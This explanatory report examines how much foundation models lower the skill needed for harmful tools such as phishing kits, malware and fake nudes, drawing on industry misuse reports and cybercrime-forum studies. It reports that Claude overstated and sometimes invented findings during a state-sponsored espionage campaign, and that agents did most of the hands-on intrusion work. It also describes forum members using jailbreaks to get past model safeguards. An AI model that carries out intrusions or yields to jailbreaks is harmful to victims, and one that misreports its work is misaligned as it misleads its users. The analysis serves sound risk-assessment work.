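# How much foundation models lower the skill needed to build narrow harmful applications

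## What it means to lower the skill needed for a harmful tool

A foundation model is a large artificial intelligence (AI) model that a developer trains on broad data and other people can adapt, or just instruct, to do many different tasks. The name comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). One of the paper's examples was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, which are the numerical settings a model learns in training. GPT-3 could manage many tasks that nobody had explicitly trained it to do, given only instructions in ordinary language. Most of today's chatbots, image generators and coding assistants use foundation models.

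The breadth of foundation models also makes them useful to people who want to cause harm. A narrow harmful application is a tool whose main use is one kind of harm, such as making fake nudes from photographs, imitating a voice for fraud, or encrypting files for ransom. Building such a tool once required a programmer, a sound engineer or a team. Researchers disagree about how much foundation models have reduced that requirement, partly because they define "skill" differently and compare AI with different alternatives.

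"Narrow" here describes the tool, not necessarily the model inside it. A website that only turns photographs of people into fake nudes may run on an image model that could draw landscapes equally well. The boundary between broad and narrow models is also loose. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) discusses how to find a definition that regulators could apply, and describes the two obvious tests, breadth of training data and range of uses, as too vague.

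### Four ways to use a foundation model

Without a foundation model, someone who wants an AI system for a single purpose has to collect and label many examples of that task, train a model on them, and write the software around it. A foundation model removes most of this work because it can take on a specific task with little labelled data, and sometimes none, as *Foundation models in brief* (2022) explains. The maker of a narrow tool starts from a finished model that someone else has already paid to develop. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

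The simplest way to use a foundation model is to prompt a hosted service. The user types a request, and the model runs on the provider's computers. This takes no programming or special hardware, but the provider can filter requests and outputs or close the account. Programmers can also connect their own website to a hosted model, so their customers never deal with the provider.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The user needs a suitable computer, owned or rented, and enough knowledge to set the model up, but can then run it without going through a model provider. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people who download such models can use and modify them without restriction.

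Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of examples to improve it at a particular task. In the cases that *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) compared, fine-tuning took less than 10 per cent of the computing used for the original training. For a very large model, that upper limit is still a lot of computing, but some methods need much less. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes communities of enthusiasts who use low-rank adaptation, a form of retraining that works on consumer-grade hardware. Regulators have often seen no need to monitor fine-tuning because it usually does little for a model's general abilities. That reasoning is weaker for narrow harms, because fine-tuning can considerably change a model's performance on a narrow task, and the maker of a narrow harmful tool only wants the model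 to do one such task.

The remaining option is to hand the task to an agent, a model connected to software tools so that it can carry out work over many steps. For programming, Hughes and colleagues explain that developers train the model to produce commands, such as an instruction to read or write a file, alongside ordinary text. Surrounding software carries out each command, returns the result to the model and repeats the cycle. With a chatbot, the user has to copy the code, run it, interpret the error message and work out what to ask next. An agent takes over much of that work, which is why Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, assess the agents of April 2026 separately from the language models of 2025. People who cannot program now make small programs this way, which programmers call "vibe coding", but faults build up in code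 that its owner cannot read.

These options combine freely. An agent can run on an open-weight model that a stranger has fine-tuned, for instance.

### What "skill" covers

A claim that AI has removed the need for skill may refer to any of four requirements: the expertise to build a tool, the expertise to operate it, money and computing power, or time. Each can change without the others, and people often trade one for another, as when someone who cannot write software pays for it. A programmer who now finishes in a day what used to take a month has saved time but gained no new ability. Experiments should therefore measure completion and speed separately, as *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) does.

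Long before foundation models, people could use harmful tools without knowing how to build them. In Hughes and colleagues' account of cybercrime, the small groups of the 1980s and early 1990s mostly built their own tools. As these communities grew during the 1990s, beginners started using tools that others had made, often with little idea of how they worked. Sellers then entered the market, but their products were hard to use, so others began selling help with configuring them. Eventually sellers found it more profitable to bundle the tool with the help and rent out both as a service. By then, poorly paid staff with almost no technical skill could run parts of the operation.

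One builder can therefore equip a very large number of users. A well-documented case is LabHost, a phishing website that opened in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, and has since closed. Phishing means tricking people into giving up passwords or bank details, usually through a false message or web page. Prosecutors said the man who ran LabHost had used his technical expertise to create it (Crown Prosecution Service, *Man who created ‘one-stop shop for phishing’ jailed*). More than 2,000 people subscribed, many of them without technical skills, and the site was used to defraud at least one million victims of more than £100 million (BBC, *Mastermind of 'one-stop shop' fraud website with one million victims jailed*). For £250 a month, subscribers could pick from a stock of fake pages or order new ones (The Irish Post, *Cyber-criminal who led ‘phishing’ website used by thousands of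 online scammers jailed*).

Cases like LabHost complicate any estimate of what AI changes. If a foundation model had made it easy for anyone to build a phishing site, LabHost's subscribers would have gained little beyond saving the fee, because they never needed to build one. The gain would be larger for harms where builders had offered no tool, or only a poor one. Hughes and colleagues distinguish harms that require a specialist to rework a model from harms that a public model makes possible without modification. The gain would also be larger for the second kind, because the user needs no builder.

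### From the tool to the harm

Making a harmful tool is only one stage of a crime. Someone must also distribute it, reach a victim with it and, in most crimes for gain, turn the result into money. Different people often handle these stages. Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026) describes a phishing service that Microsoft and Europol, the European police agency, disrupted in March 2026. One main developer worked with partners who handled marketing, payments and technical support. Thousands of criminals used the service, including people with limited expertise, and they typically also bought other services for sending mass email, hosting, and making money from the accounts they had broken into.

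The number of stages depends on the harm. A ransom scheme fails if nobody pays, but a fake sexual image made to humiliate someone does damage without any payment. Hughes and colleagues argue that programming is a fairly marginal skill in volume cybercrime, and that success depends more on administration, customer management and cashing out (converting the proceeds into money the criminal can spend). If they are right, a model that writes excellent code helps with a stage that was rarely the obstacle.

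Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put the same idea into numbers. For nine types of cyberattack they estimated four quantities, which combine as follows:

*Expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

They break the chance of success down further into the steps of the attack, and assume that the attacker must succeed at every one. The overall chance is then the product of the chances at each step, given that the attacker has got that far. They acknowledge that this is a simplification. It leaves out partial success and steps that improve an attacker's odds without being necessary.

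### Uplift and baseline

Uplift is how much better a person can do something with AI than the same kind of person could without it. The baseline is whatever that person would otherwise have used, such as web search, bought tools, hired help or older software. Bengio and colleagues use a closely related term, marginal risk, for the risk a model adds beyond that posed by existing models and other technologies.

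Usage varies more than these definitions suggest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting senses of "uplift". Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have used the word for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute has tied it to bad actors and harmful tasks, while OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. The paper also criticises the word for implying a gain, when access to AI may make no difference or even make people worse at a task. "Baseline" varies in meaning too. Some researchers use it for a measurement of the same people before they receive AI, and others for a separate group that never receives it. The paper recommends specifying which AI system, outcome, people and alternative a study compares.

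It is also hard in practice to measure how much AI lowers the skill needed. During preparatory work for *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without AI got through most of a trial laboratory procedure, which left little room for AI to show a benefit. Volunteers with AI received false details about the equipment and became confused. Finding people who are truly without AI has also become harder. Search engines now contain AI, and participants can consult a chatbot after hours, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. If the comparison group quietly uses AI, the measured benefit of AI will tend to be smaller than the real one.

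### A worked example with invented numbers

Estimates of how much a model lowers the skill needed can change severalfold with the choice of baseline. The example below uses invented figures for a fraud with three stages: making a working tool, reaching and deceiving a victim, and collecting the money.

| Invented case | Make the tool | Deceive a victim | Collect the money | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
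| Novice working alone | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2% |
| Novice with a bought kit | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 16% |
| Novice with AI | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 18% |

A novice with AI has an 18 per cent chance of success. That is nine times the 2 per cent chance of a novice working alone, and one eighth higher than the 16 per cent chance of a novice with a kit. The later stages cancel out of the ratio, which is 0.9 divided by 0.1 in the first comparison and 0.9 divided by 0.8 in the second.

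Those later stages still limit the overall chance of success. Even if the tool always worked, that chance would be only 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. If AI only doubled the chance that the novice with the kit collects the money, from 0.4 to 0.8, overall success would rise from 16 to 32 per cent. Aguirre and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to concentrate on bottleneck tasks, where a small improvement could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

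Both baselines may be correct, for different people. Not everyone can buy a kit. When Microsoft tried to buy access to the phishing service it was investigating, the operator refused to sell without a trusted intermediary. A newcomer with no criminal contacts may therefore start from about 0.1, while an established criminal starts from 0.8.

The number of people who try can also change, and a success rate does not measure this. Continuing with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 people attempt the fraud with kits and 160 succeed. If the same 1,000 switch to AI, 180 succeed. Suppose AI also attracts 2,000 newcomers who are worse at the later stages, with a 0.25 chance of deceiving a victim and a 0.2 chance of collecting the money. Only 4.5 per cent of them succeed, but they bring the total to 270, so 90 of the 110 additional successes come from people who would not otherwise have tried.

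Murray and colleagues name these effects separately. Efficacy uplift is a higher chance that an attack succeeds, volume uplift is a larger number of attacks, and target uplift is the ability to go after bigger or better-defended victims. Their figures come from estimates by experts and by language models playing the role of experts, and the researchers advise against using the exact values for decisions. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the estimated increase in harm, and no single one dominated across the nine types of attack.

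## The view that expertise no longer limits who can attack

Murray and colleagues had to estimate how AI changes the number of attackers and their chance of success, but companies that host models can observe some attackers directly. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has boldly concluded from what it has seen that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses that sentence as a heading and describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

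The argument is mainly about labour. Breaking into an organisation and profiting from it involves researching the target, preparing software, getting in, and sorting through the stolen data. A lone criminal could not assign specialists to each task as a state agency could. Anthropic argues that agents now do this work quickly and against many victims at once, so one person can run a campaign that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. None of the operations it describes depended on an entirely new method of attack. Attackers can also download ready-made agent software instead of building their own. Anthropic therefore no longer treats a sophisticated attack as a reliable sign that a state is behind it, and says that state groups and criminals now differ mainly in their goals.

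One of its cases is a lone political activist who targeted European parties, media outlets and their suppliers in spring 2026. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a search engine for tens of millions of stolen personal records. In another set of cases, suspected affiliates of an extortion group gave agents general goals and left them to work out the details of networks that the affiliates often may not have understood themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) had already reported that a criminal with only basic coding skills was selling AI-generated ransomware.

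### How Anthropic chose and scored 832 accounts

Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse, so they cannot show how common this is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), by three Anthropic researchers, provides broader evidence. It analysed 832 accounts that automated safeguards and human investigators had found and that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It left out accounts banned in the same period that lacked enough detail to classify what the user had done. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. This produced 13,873 observations.

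Each account then received a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts.

| Part of the score | Maximum points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | How clear the user's intent is, how skilled the user appears, other intelligence about the user, and efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how much the interface allows the user to automate |
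| Impact | 30 | The actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

The user's skill, which the researchers call technical sophistication, counts towards the threat part. Claude grades it from the user's prompts and use of tools, considering the expertise the work required, the user's apparent ability, whether the tools were custom-made or standard, and the depth of the capability involved.

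Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, to catch cases such as a user who has built working malware but, as far as anyone knows, has not used it. In an invented example, an account like this with 25 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and none for impact would total 50, slightly above the study's average of 46.8, although it has no known victim. The researchers accept this trade-off and state that the scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

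### What the accounts show

Of the 832 accounts, 560 (about 67 per cent) used AI to develop malware. Far fewer used it for the later stages of an attack, and only 54 used it to move through a network they had already entered. Those 54 accounts had an average score of 56.4, and this activity distinguished high-risk accounts more clearly than any other.

Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Use of the models also shifted somewhat from preparation towards work inside victims' systems, including among people of low and moderate skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that this later work once required technical knowledge, and that AI can now do it for people without that knowledge.

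The researchers also tested directly whether skill goes with risk. They removed the skill grade from the score, so that they would not be comparing it with itself, and measured its correlation with the remaining points. The correlation was 0.28, on a scale where 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. A straight-line relationship between the two therefore accounts for about 8 per cent (0.28 squared) of the variation in either one.

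Other familiar signs of expertise were no more helpful. The least skilled users averaged about 16 of the catalogued methods, and the most skilled about 20. Risk scores were similar whether people used the chat interface, connected their own software to the model, or worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An account may therefore deserve a security team's attention even if its owner seems unskilled.

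### Orchestration and the espionage campaign

Guru and colleagues propose distinguishing the most dangerous attackers by orchestration, meaning how far an attacker lets the model run the operation, rather than by skill, range of methods or interface. At the low end, a person asks for a piece of code and does everything else. At the high end, the attacker uses software to pass results from one stage to the next, and the model decides what to do along the way. The researchers expect orchestration to become the main distinguishing feature because the late-stage work that now sets high-risk accounts apart is spreading to ordinary ones.

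People who hold this view cite a spying operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

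This campaign received the maximum score of 100. Yet Guru and colleagues counted only 30 catalogued methods in it. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had used about as many, and several low-risk accounts had used more. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard, openly available security tools. Most of their own development work was connecting those tools to the model so that it could operate them.

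The people behind the campaign had expertise, however. Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated. Its members chose the targets, built the system that ran the agents, and decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, when to use stolen credentials, and which data to take. They also had to check Claude's work, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by reporting credentials that did not work. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported that Anthropic and outside specialists thought effective AI-driven attacks still required skilled people.

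The campaign is therefore good evidence that a model can do most of the hands-on work of an intrusion, but much weaker evidence that a beginner could have directed that work. In 2025 Anthropic inferred only that less experienced groups could "potentially" mount attacks on this scale, partly because the tools were ordinary.

By September 2026 Anthropic had firmer grounds, having found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated. None of the cases involved its most capable models, so they do not show the most AI can do for an attacker. But some of the attackers already had relevant skills. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* lists two Chinese undergraduates among its examples. According to Anthropic, they were studying in a school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at a security company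 and was interviewing for a job in offensive cyber operations. The lone activist is a better example of one person doing a team's work, though the account does not establish how much the activist could have done without Claude.

### How much weight the evidence can bear

A correlation of 0.28 could arise even if skill mattered a good deal. The sample leaves out people who avoided detection, used another company's model or ran an open-weight model on their own computers, and some of the most capable attackers may be among them. It also leaves out accounts with too little activity to classify, which may include beginners who gave up early. If the most and least skilled people are missing, those who remain differ less in skill, which tends to weaken any correlation with it.

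The skill grade is also uncertain. Claude infers it from what people ask for and how they use tools, but the model may have supplied much of the expertise they appear to have. Random measurement errors pull a correlation towards zero. In a hypothetical case where random error made up half the variation in both the skill grade and the remaining score, a true correlation of 0.56 would appear as 0.28. Errors could also inflate the correlation, because both measures draw on the same record of the account's activity, and a misleading record could raise or lower them together.

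Guru and colleagues also report that removing the skill grade left the ranking of accounts almost unchanged, with the top six in the same order. This adds less than it may seem to, because skill is one of several components in a 100-point total, and removing one component usually changes a total only slightly.

A more basic problem is that nobody has the same figures for attackers before AI. The claim that AI has broken the link between skill and danger can be true only if that link used to be stronger. It probably was stronger for attacks on well-defended networks, but it may never have been strong for crimes that people commit with rented tools, as LabHost's subscribers did.

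Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise from 33 to 56 per cent, since investigators who see more of an account's activity will find more to worry about. The scoring method could also have contributed. Scores are higher when a model is better able to enable the harm and when the user works through an agent, so they would rise as models improved and agents became popular, even if the same people were attacking the same targets with the same results.

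Most of the increase was also a move from low to medium risk. The American telecommunications company Verizon used an earlier version of the same data in its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, covering 793 accounts over 11 months. At most seven of them, or fewer than 1 per cent, were in the high or critical categories. The study therefore can't fully support the headline of Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, because an account could have a medium score even if the attack failed or never took place.

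Verizon's comparison of the accounts with records of actual breaches only partly supports Anthropic's view. Phishing made up 44 per cent of the AI-assisted methods for gaining entry, but its share of entry points in real breaches has barely changed in recent years. Verizon suggests that AI may help inexperienced groups write better in their victims' language without making their messages succeed more often. The breach records end in October 2025, so they miss most of the period in which Anthropic's risk ratings rose, and they do not cover fraud against individuals. Verizon also found that fewer than 2.5 per cent of the AI-assisted methods it examined were rare, and it agrees with Anthropic that AI is bringing established methods within reach of less sophisticated attackers.

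The evidence for orchestration is weaker than the evidence on skill. Guru and colleagues criticize ATT&CK for having no category for orchestration, so their own counts of catalogued methods capture it only indirectly. Their case for it rests largely on the espionage campaign, which skilled professionals ran. They are also inconsistent about timing, writing in one place that orchestration "will become" what separates attackers and in another that it already is.

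Anthropic's later cases further complicate the claim. In the September report, Anthropic calls autonomy and harm "separate axes". Autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but humans directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises. People also still chose targets, reviewed results and made money from them. The degree of autonomy is therefore a better guide to an operation's scale and cost than to its severity.

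None of this work has a comparison group without AI. Anthropic's investigators can see what people did with Claude, and they judge from experience what the same people would have managed without it. That judgement deserves some weight, since few outsiders see so many attacks in progress, but it does not measure uplift. An account that produced working malware might belong to someone who could never have written it, someone who would otherwise have bought it, or someone who could have written it with an extra afternoon's work. Controlled experiments, such as RAND's retest with agents in June 2026, are better suited to distinguishing these cases.

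## The view that crime was already easy and AI has changed little

Hughes and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Anthropic's. They studied discussions of AI on cybercrime forums and found little sign that it was letting beginners do things they could not do before. They attribute this mainly to the fact that common kinds of cybercrime no longer required much technical skill by the time chatbots arrived. They sum up their advice to industry, policymakers and police as "don't panic".

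### What beginners could already buy

The argument depends on the tools and services criminals had before AI. Beginners had been using other people's tools since the 1990s and could later rent complete services, as LabHost's subscribers did. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) described the resulting market, in which a very small core of people could find and exploit weaknesses in software, while the largest group was not technical at all and bought services, ran scams or resold products.

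People who bought a tool outright still had to find a reliable seller among swindlers and often pay a high price. According to Collier and colleagues, illegal markets generally became very large only where someone ran shared equipment and rented out its use. One example is the "booter", a service that knocks a website offline for a fee.

Zeus, a crimeware kit (ready-made criminal software for people who could not write their own), is a useful precedent for cheap AI-written code. When its source code leaked, selling copies stopped being profitable, so criminals began to offer Zeus as a service to customers who still wanted someone to run it for them.

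Much of the disagreement about AI depends on this baseline. In *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, published by Communications of the ACM, Vakaris Noreika of the security company Nord Security argues that novices gain more from AI than experienced criminals do because they start from nothing. Hughes and colleagues would reply that few novices start from nothing if they can rent a working service. On that view, most beginners would be like the novice in the earlier invented fraud example who bought a kit and gained little from AI.

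Past attackers may also have been less skilled than they seemed. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observed that people describe almost every cybercrime as a sophisticated attack, and argued that they have incentives to present ordinary events this way. If they are right, some attacks that now seem surprisingly easy for an unskilled person were never difficult.

### Barriers other than skill

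Hughes and colleagues treat cybercriminals as small technology businesses. They take this approach from *Silicon den*, in which Anderson, Clayton and colleagues ask what a particular crime needs to get started, what keeps newcomers out, how it can grow, and what eventually limits it. Technical skill is only one possible barrier. Another is finance, because criminals cannot raise venture capital and have to pay for new products out of their profits. A summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper compares this to running a technology company on the finances of an ice-cream stall. Hughes and colleagues infer that criminals have little incentive to experiment and that truly disruptive innovations are rare.

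Growth in the number of scams can also reduce what each attempt earns. If AI makes a scam cheaper to run, more people run it and compete for the same victims or advertising money. Lowering the cost of one task therefore need not raise criminal income to a similar degree, although victims may still receive far more scam messages.

The researchers judge how much has changed by comparing the present with two imagined futures. In the future with the larger change, which they call the Stand-Alone Complex, agents do most of the work of a criminal gang and one person can run the whole business. People would still have to look after unreliable tools and respond to police and technology companies, and rival operations would compete for limited resources such as infected computers.

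The researchers call the smaller change Vibercrime, after "vibe coding". In this scenario, chatbots save experienced programmers some time and help more newcomers get started, but the business stays much the same. Many of the newcomers sell poor products built on code they do not understand. The definition is not entirely consistent, because in one passage the researchers say that Vibercrime would also drastically cut the staff needed to start and expand an operation, which would change the business considerably. Either way, they conclude that even this smaller scenario may overstate what had happened by the end of 2025.

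### How the researchers chose and read the threads

The study used CrimeBB, an archive that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collects from underground and dark-web forums. The archive holds about 100 million posts, though the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes that figure as the number analysed. The researchers searched the archive for 13 terms and found 808,526 matching threads. They then dropped threads that began before November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, which left 97,895 running up to 10 December 2025.

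Many of these threads have little to do with AI. The search terms included "model" and "prompt", which have other common meanings, and one matching post was enough to include a whole thread.

Two researchers read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics that a statistical program had identified. They used a language model, run on their own computers, to pick out the other 2,603 as relevant to coding or hacking with AI. One of them also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

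The researchers also used the language model to separate threads in which AI had helped someone past a barrier from threads about other uses of AI. It put 106 threads in the first category, but when the researchers read the threads, they found that it had chosen the wrong category almost every time. They discarded the categories, although about 80 per cent of the threads it had picked were relevant. The study therefore has no usable count of people whom AI helped past a barrier, and its conclusion about beginners depends on the researchers' reading of the threads.

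The researchers also warn that the threads the model picked would have given a "wholly misleading" picture by themselves. Those threads were longer and more detailed than usual, and made AI-assisted coding look much more common than it was. The random samples revealed other uses of AI that the researchers had not thought to ask the model to find.

### What forum members gained

Members who could already program found coding assistants convenient. They used the assistants for ordinary software tasks, instead of searching for error messages or consulting reference sheets, but spent more time checking the code. Many of the success stories came from people's day jobs and hobbies. One member had spent an hour trying ten scripts for sorting email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time.

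Beginners had more trouble with chatbots. Forum members explained that someone who does not understand a program cannot tell which part has failed and will struggle to ask the chatbot for a correction. Existing scripts were a simpler choice, and their makers often gave them away once they became less effective. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a member using a language model to discover a new software vulnerability, and no serious malware for sale that had a model built into it.

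Some criminals do think AI has made entry easier. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, quote one who wrote that AI had "lowered the barrier a little bit" for scripts and phishing emails, but that good malware still required advanced knowledge. Another wrote that AI "democratises crime" and worried about what a beginner who can barely code might do with it.

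Hughes and colleagues found the most successful use of AI in schemes that already relied on volume and earned little per attempt. Members filled websites with generated text to collect advertising income, or produced cheap e-books. They typically earned a few hundred dollars a week, and the work still involved a lot of copying, editing and checking. AI also helped people running many fake accounts make them look less automated. Other uses of AI were hurting some of these businesses. Website owners blamed Google's AI summaries for taking their visitors, and romance scammers complained that lonely people were talking to chatbots instead.

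Another forum archive gives a rough indication of where criminals are using AI. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) examined 373,024 posts and comments from nine fraud-related communities on the dark-web forum Dread, dated from February 2018 to January 2026. Only 1,102 of them, or 0.30 per cent, contained a term from its list of AI vocabulary. Of these, 682 were in the hacking community and only eight were in the two communities concerned with exploiting banks and laundering money, compared with about 52 expected at the average rate.

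This pattern fits the claim that AI has done little for the later stages of fraud. It is limited evidence, though, because how often people mention AI does not show whether they use it. The count also misses some discussion because the vocabulary did not include the bare term "AI". But Sundriyal and colleagues overstate the case when they write that AI "saturates" the communities where criminals share knowledge, since AI terms appeared in only 1.04 per cent of the content even in the hacking community.

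### The "dark" chatbots

From 2023, sellers on most of the major forums advertised "dark" chatbots, claiming that they had no safeguards and often that they had been trained on criminal material. These products attracted a lot of press coverage. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access and long discussions about the future of hacking, but no significant evidence that buyers had learned from the chatbots or used them to make working tools. The apparent developers of one well-known product eventually admitted that it was a mainstream chatbot with the restrictions removed, and that anyone could get the same or better results elsewhere.

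Dupont and colleagues found similar disappointment in a smaller set of forums. They selected 163 conversations from January to July 2025, with 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors. The conversations mentioned 27 AI products made for crime, but 21 came up only once or twice. Experienced members dismissed many of the products as marketing stunts or scams. The researchers concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity".

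Some of the 21 forums in their sample admit people only by invitation or after vetting, whereas anyone can join the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied. The disappointment was therefore not confined to beginners' forums. ReliaQuest, a security company, offers an economic explanation: effective AI attack tools are expensive to build and still unreliable, so the underground market mostly sells access to existing models.

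However, a poor "dark" chatbot is weak evidence that AI is of little use to criminals. Forum members often rejected these products because ordinary chatbots were better. Forum reviews are also indirect evidence of what these products do, and researchers who have bought and tested them can say more.

### Safeguards and the company of other criminals

Hughes and colleagues attribute the small effect partly to safeguards. Early on, members easily found jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. From late 2024 they complained that jailbreaks for the major commercial models were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some turned to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the copy on the user's computer. But they found those models slower and less capable, as well as demanding to run.

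This finding complicates the argument that crime was already easy. If safeguards held beginners back, the models could have helped them more than they did, and the small effect depends partly on safeguards continuing to work. It also depends on how far open-weight models lag behind commercial ones, and that gap can change.

The researchers also cite a service that sold AI-generated fake nudes in 2023. They reason that people would not pay for these images if the major models made them for anyone who asked, and they suggest tracking prices to measure how well safeguards work. That is sensible, but this seller charged one dollar a picture, so the safeguards may have made such a service harder to build while doing very little to stop people from using one.

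Beginners also want other people's company. Forum members learn from each other, show off, and come to see themselves as part of a hacking culture. Hughes and colleagues think this matters as much to newcomers as technical knowledge does. Members complained when others posted text written by chatbots, and one wrote that human interaction was their reason for coming to the forum. A chatbot can explain a technique, but it does not provide a reputation or trusted contacts. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will replace criminal communities, although it applies less to people who want to commit a single offence without joining a community.

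### People and successes missing from the forums

The data in the study's first version, from March 2026, ended before the agents of 2026 were available. The researchers have since extended the sample to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads. They found that vibe coding had become widespread in the underground, but that only people who already had skills were using it effectively. The extension partly answers the objection that their findings were out of date. But the researchers closely read only 575 threads for it, 548 of which the language model had selected, so it relies even more heavily on the method that they had found misleading when used alone.

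A harder problem is that successful criminals may keep quiet. Dupont and colleagues point out that forum members have reason to withhold valuable knowledge, and that some people posting are security analysts pretending to be criminals. Hughes and colleagues reply that someone with a reliable method could sell it or earn status by demonstrating it, so real gains should have produced guides and tools on the forums, as earlier innovations did.

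That reply is persuasive for specialised tools, but less so for general-purpose agents. Forum members who asked for certain automated bots were told to use legitimate companies' agents, which could already do much of the work. If an ordinary subscription is enough, criminals may have nothing to sell, and a beginner who gets all the help they need from an agent may never visit a forum.

The researchers do not always take a lack of discussion as a sign of failure. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, and they suggest that members may have stopped talking about the technique because it worked. They have some basis for treating this case differently, since members had reported successes during the peak. But a low number of threads then cannot show whether a technique failed without other evidence.

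Open forums also leave out many offenders. Lusthaus (2025) describes cybercriminals who work in organised, company-like groups such as DarkSide and REvil, which carried out major ransomware attacks in 2021. Such groups can develop tools privately. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see closed groups or people who communicate only in private, and that some communities may have moved to services such as Discord and Telegram. Their evidence is strongest for ordinary members of established forums, while Anthropic chose its published cases because they were unusual, so both sources could be accurate about the people they cover.

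First-time offenders outside the hacking world are the most important omission for the question of skill. Someone who wants a fake nude of an acquaintance doesn't need a criminal forum or a way to launder money. Dupont and colleagues chose to exclude discussions of such images, partly because they came mainly from low-level hacking forums. This removed some of the people most likely to have gained a new ability. Hughes and colleagues included these discussions and consider harassment with AI, especially of women, a more urgent problem than AI's effects on traditional cybercrime.

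## The view that the answer differs from harm to harm

Hughes and colleagues' contrast between harassment and traditional cybercrime suggests that foundation models may lower the skill needed to cause harm by different amounts for different harms. On this view, no single figure, including an average, can describe the effect, because a model removes the hard part of some harms and an easy part of others. Most of the work in making a convincing fake nude used to be image editing, which took skill. Writing the message was rarely the hardest part of a fraud.

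*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for judging one harm at a time. The method considers the marginal risk of open-weight models compared with closed models and older technology such as web search. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of open models in this way.

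### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. The analyst picks one harm and goes through six steps:

1. Identify the threat: what the harm is, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is. A lone hacker and a state agency have different methods and resources.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm people already suffer without open models.
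3. Describe the existing defences, which may be technical (a spam filter) or legal (a ban on distributing certain images).
4. Look for evidence of added risk. A model that repeats biological facts already on Wikipedia adds little, and email filters can catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. The added risk is larger if the model makes something new possible or produces more material than the police can handle.
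5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve or become cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies, each on a different type of misuse, against these steps. Only one, on child sexual abuse material, covered all six. The researchers stress that a study missing a step may still be correct, but it can't show by itself that open models add risk. For example, a study of disinformation showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write but left out the cost of distributing it, which the researchers think is probably much larger.

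According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

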